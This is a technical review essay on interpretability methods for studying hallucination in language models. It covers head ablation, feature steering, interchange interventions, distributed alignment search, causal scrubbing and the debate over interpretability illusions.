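|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | −2 | 0 |
| Resisting | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the experiment, removing the resisting heads raised the hallucination rate even after the driving heads had been removed. The resisting heads therefore evidently counteract the false premise directly, not only in response to the driving heads.

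In three of the models, the joint ablation removed 30 heads from each group, whereas the driving-head ablation removed 47, 50 or 64. The joint rate might have been higher partly because the joint ablation left more driving heads working. The inference is safer in the two Qwen models, where both ablations removed the same number of driving heads, although the random control removed only 30 heads and the joint ablation removed 60 in total.

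Nobody measured how later layers responded. Compensation there may have made the driving heads' effect look smaller than it was. But the effect was still clear and in the expected direction, so compensation does not undermine the conclusion as it would one based on a null result.

### When the default answer is "no"

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of hallucination, in which a model answers "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in an image. They tested five models, choosing absent objects that often appear alongside the ones present.

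They added enough noise to the image's tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time to its value in the clean run:

effect = right answer's lead after restoring − its lead with the noisy image

They assigned a block to the "grounding pathway" if its effect was larger on questions the model had answered correctly, and to the "hallucination pathway" if its effect was larger on questions where the model had hallucinated. Together, the two pathways contained between 36% and 75% of all blocks, depending on the model.

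Halving or quartering the output of the hallucination blocks lowered the hallucination rate by 2 to 14 percentage points on 400 new questions. In LLaVA, the researchers weakened only the ten strongest blocks, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. Weakening the same number of random blocks raised the hallucination rate by 0.7 to 7.2 points in the three models where they tried it. This rules out the possibility that weakening arbitrary blocks makes these models say "no" more often.

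They then weakened the grounding blocks instead. Each cell gives accuracy first and the hallucination rate second, on 100 questions.

| Model | Intact | Half strength | Quarter strength | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86% / 12% | 87% / 14% | 88% / 16% | 50% / 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 89% / 10% | 88% / 8% | 79% / 30% | 50% / 0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 81% / 26% | 79% / 32% | 60% / 2% | 50% / 0% |
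| InternVL3-8B | 87% / 20% | 88% / 16% | 75% / 50% | 51% / 48% |
| InternVL3-14B | 87% / 20% | 89% / 8% | 52% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

With the grounding blocks removed, four models answered "no" to every question and InternVL3-8B guessed. If a study counted only hallucinations, removing the pathway for visual evidence would appear to eliminate hallucination in four of the five models. In LLaVA, the same count would show hallucination tripling after a partial reduction and disappearing after a complete one. These rates depend on the answer each model defaults to without its evidence, and that default may be unrelated to what the blocks normally do.

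Liu and colleagues take the different kinds of collapse as confirmation that the two pathways carry different information. They also describe a double dissociation: suppressing the hallucination pathway reduces hallucination with little harm, while suppressing the grounding pathway destroys performance. But they compared partly suppressing the hallucination pathway with completely removing the grounding pathway. Halving the strength of the grounding blocks in InternVL3-14B reduced hallucination from 20% to 8% and slightly raised accuracy. That drop is only six answers, but halving the strength of the hallucination blocks lowered the rate by just 6.5 points in the larger test.

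A drift towards answering "no" could also explain some of the benefit of weakening the hallucination blocks. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points. But if half the questions are about absent objects, a 14-point fall in false "yes" answers should by itself raise accuracy by 7 points. If accuracy stayed level instead, correct "yes" answers must also have fallen by 14 points. Reporting missed objects as well as invented ones would show whether this happened.

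The "grounding" label is also open to question. On hallucinated questions, restoring these blocks pushed the model towards the false answer. Liu and colleagues infer that the blocks' visual representations had come to carry the non-visual answer. The result may have a simpler explanation, because the clean run on those questions ended in the false answer. Restoring any block that carries the model's decision would therefore bring that answer back, and the block would qualify as "grounding" even if it held no information about the image.

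### Features that a probe reads and features that a model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe's direction into learned features to test which of them the model itself uses. They used an existing probe that separates true statements from false ones, and told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively. Because the model was told to lie, the results are relevant to hallucination only as a test of the method.

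They ranked the 16,384 features at layer 20 in two ways. One ranking used how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's, and the other used the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, although chance would give about two. The researchers then subtracted the contributions of chosen features from the residual stream:

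new stream = old stream − sum of (feature activation × feature direction)

This leaves in place whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error cannot cause the effect.

Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers between "True" and "False", and removing 54 flipped 27%. Sets of the same size flipped about 6% if they ranked highly only for the probe and 1% if they were random. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

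The size of the disturbance does not explain the difference. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the stream's length and changed 6.1% of answers, while 16 shared features made up 5.7% and changed 12.1%. The aligned features changed the probe's reading more. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction matters. A small group of features accounts for much of its effect.

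The contrast was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared set changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only set changed 8.5%. This difference is weak evidence that the probe-only features are mere readouts. The random control is also weak, because most learned features are inactive on any given input and subtracting an inactive feature does nothing.

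When the shared features were removed, 86 answers in a sample of 800 statements changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence for "True". However, 710 of the original answers were "True", so most changes were bound to go in that direction. The removal changed 12.1% of the answers that were originally "True" and 4.4% of those that were originally "False". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The shared features therefore influence which word the model outputs, but removing them did not make its answers more truthful.

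### Known-entity features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they scored each feature at the name's last token:

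separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find unknown-entity features. For each kind of feature, they then selected the one whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. The unknown-entity feature is active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

They propose that the chat version of the model uses these features to decide whether to decline a question. To test this, they added a feature's direction to the residual stream at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown instead of declining.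 The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to the original state leaves a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with that state, compared with 0.999 in the gentler of Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiments on confidence. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same strength, which tests whether adding any vector of that size would make the model decline to answer. This control cannot show whether the feature they studied has the same effect at the strengths it reaches on real questions.

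Ferrando and colleagues also altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than their steering experiment that the model uses the direction, because the change added nothing unusually large to the stream. But it removed the direction at every token and every layer, including whatever other features contribute along it, and the random features were a control only for steering.

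A possible mechanism involves some later heads that retrieve facts by attending to the entity's name, and attend to it more when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for famous names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Counting only refusals after an ablation would miss this change in attention.

The team detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as statements that the model lacks access to real-time information. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the same two features, also counts replies that express uncertainty or reject the question's premise. A reply that no such player exists would therefore count as abstaining in the audit, but the team's phrase search might miss it.

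In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On their account, the features that produce "I don't know" are active by default, and known-entity features suppress them when the model recognises a name. They suggest that hallucination often results when this suppression happens by mistake. When they activated the known-answer features for an unfamiliar person, the model answered that he played chess.

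Both accounts explain why a model might invent an answer instead of abstaining, a distinction that the accuracy tests on H-Neurons mostly missed. But showing that activating a feature can produce a hallucination doesn't show that the feature causes the hallucinations users see. The natural cases to test are questions about half-familiar names, which a model might recognise without knowing the fact asked for. Ferrando and colleagues discarded these intermediate cases to get a clean contrast. An experimenter could take such questions that a model answers falsely, lower the known-entity feature to its value on unfamiliar names, and check whether the model abstains.

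### Steering that corrects nothing

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained probes to predict wrong answers to 500 TriviaQA questions in seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They then steered each model by adding or subtracting the direction separating the average activations for right and wrong answers. They did this in one layer, at the last position before the answer, at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, strength and sign.

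They suggest that the direction may only be correlated with hallucination or that the steering may have been badly calibrated, and say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Elsewhere they describe probe directions as correlates of the process and not its mechanism, which goes further than the evidence.

A model could use the information in the probe's direction and still fail this test. One reason is that the test counted only exact matches with the right answer, so a model that switched to "I'm not sure" would have scored zero, as in the accuracy tests on H-Neurons.

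The probe's direction may also differ from the one that later layers read. Suppose that wrong answers differ from right ones mainly along one axis, which later layers ignore, and slightly along a second axis, which they use. The average difference points almost entirely along the first:

direction = (0.995, 0.1)

effect of one unit on the false answer's lead = (0, −1) · (0.995, 0.1) = −0.1

Adding three units lowers the lead by 0.3. If the lead was 2, it falls to 1.7 and the answer stays the same, even though the model uses some of the information the probe detects.

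Roy and colleagues changed only one position in one layer, so copies of the information elsewhere could have kept the false answer in place, and later layers could have compensated for the change. The probes were also weak at that position, with ROC-AUCs between 0.48 and 0.66. Pythia-160M, which had the lowest score, had no detectable signal to steer with.

The 0% correction rate also raises doubt because it held even when the models sampled their answers, which should make some wrong answers right by chance. The steering may have damaged the answers, or the scoring may have missed correct ones. Roy and colleagues do not report how often steering changed an answer at all, or a case where the same procedure changed some other behaviour. Without such a positive control, a null result could mean that the intervention never worked.

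Liu and colleagues' experiments show that probe directions can appear to have no effect if researchers test too few settings. In InternVL3-8B, the team added probe directions to the outputs of the attention heads whose probes were most accurate. With 12 heads, the counts of right and wrong answers did not change at any of three strengths. With 96 heads and a higher strength, hallucination rose from 20% to 74%.

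The stronger result is not clear evidence of use either, because the model said "yes" to 86 of the 100 questions, up from 57. Steering the other way reduced hallucination by 11 points on new questions and lowered accuracy by one point. If half of those questions were about absent objects, correct "yes" answers must have fallen by about 13 points. The directions evidently influence whether the model answers "yes" or "no", but these results don't show that they control whether it detects the objects that are present.

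### Which designs support a causal role?

Some work uses causal language without intervening. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, score learned features in Gemma-2-9B by

score = activation × (direction · (wrong answer's output weights − right answer's output weights))

This score estimates a feature's direct effect on the wrong answer's lead, ignoring the final normalisation. A probe using the 100 highest-scoring features detected hallucinations with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.80 on TriviaQA. The paper calls these features "mechanistically responsible", but its comparisons replace them with other features and measure detection again, which tests whether the features predict hallucinations, not whether they cause them. Ferrando and colleagues report a separate "uncertainty" feature that detects wrong answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.73. They more cautiously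 present it as a predictor and did not steer the model with it.

| Study | Intervention | Control | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* | Zeroing driving and resisting heads | Random heads | A causal role in following false premises |
| Liu and colleagues | Weakening hallucination blocks | Random blocks in three models | A causal effect on "yes" and "no", perhaps partly through bias |
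| Tiwari and colleagues | Subtracting features | Probe-only and random features | A causal effect on "True" and "False" |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Adding an entity direction | Random features | That the direction can control refusal |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Removing the unknown-entity direction | None of matching kind | That the model probably uses it to refuse |
| Roy and colleagues | Adding a probe direction | No positive control | Prediction, with causation unresolved |
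| *HalluSAE* | None | Other features | Prediction |

Of these studies, the one on attention heads has the strongest design for testing a claim about hallucination. The experimenters chose the two groups of heads before the test and predicted opposite effects, which then appeared on new examples in five models. The main weakness is that they set the heads' activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from a matched prompt. They could repeat the test by giving the driving heads their activations from the neutral question while the model reads the misleading one, then measuring the false answer's lead at the first token of the answer. If the lead fell about as far as it does with zeros, the choice of zero could not explain the effect.

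## What do interchange interventions require that ablation does not?

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation with its activation from a matched prompt. An experimenter with a hypothesis about what the component represents can predict which answer the model should give after the swap, instead of only checking whether the output changes. The intervention succeeds only if the model gives that answer.

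Ablation needs no such hypothesis. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation studies are meant to show whether a model uses a concept, not how. Suppose zeroing a component makes a model abstain on a question it used to answer. The component may have carried information about whether the model knows the answer, or the damage may have made every answer less likely.

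Swapping also avoids one of the errors described earlier. If a component outputs 10 on every prompt, an interchange intervention replaces that 10 with another 10, so it can never make the component look important. Steering the component might still change the output, which is why Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues separate learning how to control a network from learning how it works.

### When does a simple model describe a network?

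The hypothesis is a small causal model, H, with a few variables and rules. An alignment assigns a part of the network, L, to each variable in H and includes a translation, τ, from that part's values to the variable's values.

H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if the following holds for every input x and every intervention that sets network variables I to values i:

τ(L(x; I ← i)) = H(τ(x); τ(I ← i))

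On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, then translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention, then runs the simple model. Both routes must give the same result.

Nobody can check every intervention in a large network, so experimenters test a sample of swaps. Each swap uses a base input, which the network processes, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value:

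1. Run the network on the source input and record the activation of the aligned part.
2. Run the network on the base input, with the recorded activation in place of its own.
3. Run the simple model on the base input, giving the variable the value it has on the source input.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network ordinarily agrees with the simple model.

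The experimenter doesn't have to decide which activation stands for which value, because the simple model computes the value from the source input. However, the alignment fails if two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable.

### An illustration: "entity known?"

As a hypothetical example, suppose a simple model of hallucination has one variable, "entity known?". The model answers if the value is yes and abstains if it is no. An experimenter aligns this variable with some part of the network's state at the last token of the entity's name.

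| Base question | Source question | Prediction after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Famous player | Invented player | Abstains |
| Invented player | Famous player | Answers, so it has to make something up |
| Famous player | Another famous player | Answers |
| Invented player | Another invented player | Abstains |

The first two rows test the variable in both directions. The second is more interesting for hallucination because the swap should make the model invent facts about someone who doesn't exist.

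Suppose the experimenter tests 100 pairs. The base and source share the variable's value in 50 of them, and all 50 outputs match the prediction. The values differ in the other 50 pairs, and 30 of those outputs match.

IIA = (50 + 30) / 100 = 80%

The 80% score is less impressive than it looks, because the score is only 30 out of 50, or 60%, on the pairs where the hypothesis predicts a change. If the intact model always follows the simple model, even a component with no influence would score 50% on the full set, because swapping it would leave every answer unchanged, which is correct for half of the pairs.

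The pairs that share a value are still useful for testing whether an activation from another input disrupts the model even when the variable stays the same. Kumaran and colleagues' swap experiment used same-confidence donors for this.

The two directions also need separate scores. The 30 matches might include all 25 swaps that should produce abstention but only five of the 25 that should produce an answer. In that case the "yes" value would be necessary for answering but rarely sufficient.

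A simple causal model whose only variable is whether to answer or abstain would not cover every hallucination. *HACK* (2025) used prompts designed to make language models answer wrongly despite having the right knowledge, and found that the models did so in 3% to 14% of cases. The causal model would not distinguish these wrong answers from right ones.

### Variables spread across neurons

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that swapping individual neurons assumes each variable is encoded in a particular set of neurons. But a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

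*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20°, so each of its two neurons carries a mixture of both inputs. The output is "true" if the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), taking the first input's value from the source should change the output to "true".

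| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with neuron 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with the first input's direction from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping neuron 1 fails even though the network really does keep track of the first input. It stores that input along the direction a = (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. For a single direction of length 1, the swap used in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) comes to

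new state = b + (s·a − b·a) × a

where b is the base state and s the source state. Here s·a is 1 and b·a is 0, so the swap adds exactly one unit of a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions instead of requiring the experimenter to know them. It rotates the state with a matrix R, replaces the coordinates assigned to the variable, and rotates the result back:

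new state = R⁻¹(Proj₀(R(b)) + Proj₁(R(s)))

Proj₁ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, and Proj₀ keeps only the others. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the simple model's predictions as often as possible. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the method to study how models choose the right pronoun.

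Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair match. DAS reached an IIA of 100% on the data used for the search, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%.

They also found a perfect alignment in a language model fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another. The aligned variable was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But when they searched within the aligned subspace, they could split it almost perfectly into parts that identified the two words, so the subspace was storing the words rather than the relation between them. A subspace that passes a test for "entity known?" might similarly store the entity's identity,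 with later layers computing whether the model has any information about that entity.

### Testing four explanations of the same behaviour

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a larger model in *Interpretability at Scale*. They told Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, to say "yes" only if a price fell between two limits. It answered correctly 85% of the time. They then compared four simple models of how Alpaca might solve the task, using Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. All four models solve the task perfectly, so behaviour alone could not distinguish them.

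Swaps can separate the two hypotheses because they predict different answers. Suppose the base question asks whether $4 lies between $2 and $6, and the source question asks whether $0.50 lies between $1 and $5. If the variable is "above the lower limit?", its source value is "no", so swapping it in should change the base answer to "no". If the variable is the mid-point of the range, its source value is $3. The base price of $4 is $1 from that mid-point, which is less than half the width of the base range ($2), so the answer should still be "yes".

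| Hypothesised variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit? | 90% | About 50% |
| Above the lower limit? Below the upper limit? | 86% | About 50% |
| Mid-point of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | About 60% |

The first two hypotheses clearly did better. The alignment for "above the lower limit?" scored 95% on a price range other than the one it was learned on. The alignment for both limits scored 83% when the researchers added irrelevant text and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

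These transfer tests mattered because a flexible search can also find chance patterns. In a similar model with random weights, which could not do the task, the search found alignments with an IIA as high as 69%, close to the 66% that always predicting the most common answer would have scored. The random model's alignment fell to 0% in the transfer tests.

Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search does not show that a variable is absent. The network may represent it in a nonlinear way that the method cannot capture, or the researchers may not have thought of the right simple model.

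*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a very different result from the same method. The variable was the digit carried from one column to the next in arithmetic. Each swap should have changed exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap with no effect would score zero. On 64 held-out pairs, the model produced the exact predicted answer once in one version and eight times in another, for IIAs of 1.6% and 12.5%. Scores were similarly low on the data used to choose the alignment, so poor generalisation does not explain the result.

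### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a network also implies that many things don't matter. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests these implications by resampling everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head affects the model's decision to answer only by carrying information about whether the entity is known. On a question about a famous player, the method replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly chosen question about another known entity. If the hypothesis leaves out a component, the method replaces that component's output with its output on any randomly chosen question. The method works backwards from the model's output and applies the same rule at every step, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should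 perform as well as before.

Redwood Research measured performance on a scale where the intact model scores 100% and randomly shuffled labels score 0%. The researchers first tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. These hypotheses recovered between 72% and 88% of its performance, and the most detailed one scored lowest. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple textbook account recovered only 35%. When the researchers allowed information to flow along additional paths, including one that compares three consecutive tokens instead of one, the score rose to 86%.

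As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note, causal scrubbing never intervenes on the simple model. It swaps activations only between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, so it always predicts that the behaviour will stay the same. In the 100-pair example, this would be like testing only the 50 pairs that share a value. Causal scrubbing therefore can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every known entity in a test is famous, a head that detects fame will be mistaken for one that detects knowledge.

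The score can also make an incomplete hypothesis look better than it is. Some components make the right answer less likely, as the copy-suppression head does on the indirect object task. If a hypothesis leaves out such a component, scrambling that component may improve performance and make up for errors elsewhere. Combining so many inputs can also put the model in the unnatural states described earlier.

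Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, has since written that he still considered this method the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. But he said it had mainly produced negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability work a few months later. He suspected that others avoided the method partly because it made their explanations look bad.

### Self-repair after a swap

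An interchange intervention measures a total effect, which later layers can partly or fully offset, just as they can with an ablation. Suppose a model's score for answering is 3 higher than its score for abstaining, and a swap that changes "entity known?" from yes to no directly lowers that difference by 5. If later layers add back 3, the difference is 1 and the model still answers. The swap counts as a failure even though its direct effect was large.

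Ahmad and colleagues measured the margin in their swap experiments. Counting only changed verdicts would probably have missed much of the effect they found.

A failed swap is therefore about as ambiguous as an ablation that changes nothing. In both cases, the checks are to measure the lead as well as the answer and to freeze the components suspected of compensating.

A successful interchange test is more informative than a drop in performance after ablation. Many kinds of damage can make a model less accurate, but few will make it produce one particular new answer, such as the exact number predicted in the arithmetic test. Compensation is also unlikely to cause a success, because it usually pushes the output back towards the original answer. An interchange test can still succeed for the wrong reasons, and this is more likely when there are only two possible outputs. If the model can only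 answer or abstain, damage that makes it abstain will match every prediction of abstention.

### How many swaps are enough?

IIA is an estimate from a sample, and the samples are often small. Certified interventional fidelity, the method proposed by Asiaee, adds a guaranteed margin of error. If the number of swaps, n, is fixed in advance, the simplest version is

margin of error = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

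where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. With δ at 5%, the margin for the 100 pairs above is 13.6 percentage points, so the true IIA could be anywhere from 66% to 94%. For the 50 pairs that differ, the margin is 19 points, and the interval runs from 41% to 79%.

Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the evidence looks strong, which makes these intervals too narrow. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every swap, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. One way to construct them is to replace δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all n. After 100 swaps, the margin is then 26 points instead of 13.6. A more elaborate version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little.

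The guarantee assumes that each score lies between 0 and 1 and that experimenters draw the inputs independently from a stated population. They must also state how they choose the interventions. They may test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to match the original population. If they search many components and report the best, they have to divide δ among all the components they searched.

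Asiaee tried the method on the compressed image classifiers mentioned earlier. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, it took 64 trials with the narrower intervals, and 1,141 with the simple ones, to establish that the best compressed classifier agreed with the original network at least 90% of the time. When the chance was 50%, none of the compressed classifiers reached 90% agreement.

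Asiaee ran GPT-2 on corrupted versions of the indirect object prompts and restored the clean activations of small groups of heads. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97% of the margin, and 357 trials were enough to show that the true average was at least 95%. Restoring just the three name-movers recovered 96%, although removing them had lowered the margin only slightly in the experiments described earlier.

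The certificate covers only sampling error. Asiaee states that the certificate does not show whether the simple model captures the network's causal structure, or whether the chosen score measures the right thing.

### Published tests related to hallucination

No published study appears to report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a variable like "entity known?". Ferrando and colleagues studied known-entity features, which are closely related, but they added large vectors instead of swapping in natural values. Kumaran and colleagues swapped natural states and predicted whether the model's stated confidence would rise or fall.

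*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses variables located with DAS to estimate whether a model's output is correct. This links interchange tests to error detection, but the variables represent parts of the task the model is solving, not whether it is hallucinating.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a detector that uses a model's internal states to classify whether its use of a software tool is grounded in the context. The researchers took the state at one token from an ungrounded run and inserted it into a grounded one. The detector then classified the tool use as ungrounded in 96% of cases, even though the surrounding text was still grounded. This shows that the detector relies on the state at that token, but it doesn't show what causes the model to produce ungrounded output.

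The closest match is *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026), which swapped states between right and wrong answers to the same prompt, so it didn't need matched questions. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found 27 prompts that produced at least two correct and two hallucinated continuations. For eight of these prompts, Akarlar replaced the residual stream at one layer and one position in one run with the state from another run.

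| Swap | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated state into a correct run: run becomes hallucinated | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct state into a hallucinated run: run becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Trying the prompt again gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. Inserting a correct state from a different prompt, or a state from another hallucinated run, corrected 12.5%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination starts easily and is hard to reverse.

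The evidence for correction is weak. Each rate comes from only 24 trials, and 33.3% is the best result from 28 layers. Its p-value of 0.025 against the retry rate doesn't account for choosing the best layer. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by 28 to account for this gives a threshold just under 0.002. The paper also gives three different rates for a single correcting swap at layer 20, namely 12.5% (three successes), 29.2% (seven) and 33.3% (eight).

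Inserting hallucinated states has a much larger effect, but all the control swaps were attempts at correction. Wrong answers also far outnumber right ones, so inserting a state from another run might make a correct answer wrong whether or not that run hallucinated. Swapping states between two correct runs of the same prompt would test this.

It is also unclear whether the swap did much more than replace one first word with another. The two runs usually diverge at the first generated word, and the main experiment replaced the state at the position where the model reads that word. An experimenter could check whether the swap transfers more than the first word by pairing correct and hallucinated runs that begin with the same word and swapping states later in the answer.

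## Can an interchange test be passed for the wrong reason?

An interchange test can succeed through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. This risk is greatest when a search method such as distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses what to swap, because the search keeps whatever direction produces the predicted answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

### A silent path in a three-neuron network

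Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. Neuron h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value on every input.

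Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Copied from the source | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

Copying both h₁ and h₂ leaves the output unchanged, but copying one direction that mixes them produces exactly the predicted output. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁, and copying the mixed direction spreads that difference over both neurons. This moves h₂ to 2, a value it never has on natural inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 100% for this direction, as for h₃.

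### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The variable was the position of the repeated name, and a successful swap makes the model choose that name instead of the correct one. They used DAS to find one direction in a feed-forward layer between the heads that write this information and the name-movers that read it. Earlier circuit work had found no significant role for that layer.

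They measured how much each swap reduced the correct name's margin, as a percentage of the original margin. A 100% reduction means the average margin fell to zero.

| Swapped at the last token | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
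| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the whole layer slightly increased the margin, while swapping one learned direction inside it removed nearly half of it. The matrix that converts the layer's 3,072 neurons into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream must erase at least 2,304 directions. These directions are disconnected, like h₁, and the learned direction depends heavily on them.

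The researchers tested the direction on new names, objects and templates, so the result is not due to memorising particular sentences. They also replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore expect to find such directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. A search for an "entity known?" direction could succeed in any of those layers, including ones that play no part in whether the model answers.

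### Is it really an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that natural activations usually vary along some directions that later weights erase, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part.

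Their main example is h₃, the one neuron that carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that cannot reach the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. h₃ would therefore also be an illusion by that test.

This calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which the original code rescales to 1, as Wu and colleagues note. A swap along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5, so the loss disappears, although they expect rescaling to increase it. The mixed direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6, which is better than the 1.8 from h₃. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network under either scaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions reach the residual stream instead of one.

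Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 effect too weak to count as a discovery. The swap changed 4.2% of answers, whereas the model solves about 92% of the original sentences. They point out that a reduction in margin can look large when the margin is tiny. If a model's probability for one of two names falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the probability barely changes. The average margin in Makelov and colleagues' experiment was about 3.5, however, so this example doesn't apply to it. Makelov and colleagues had also already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size would change the answer.

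Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model give the wrong city for a landmark. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, and they would not expect it to work for other facts.

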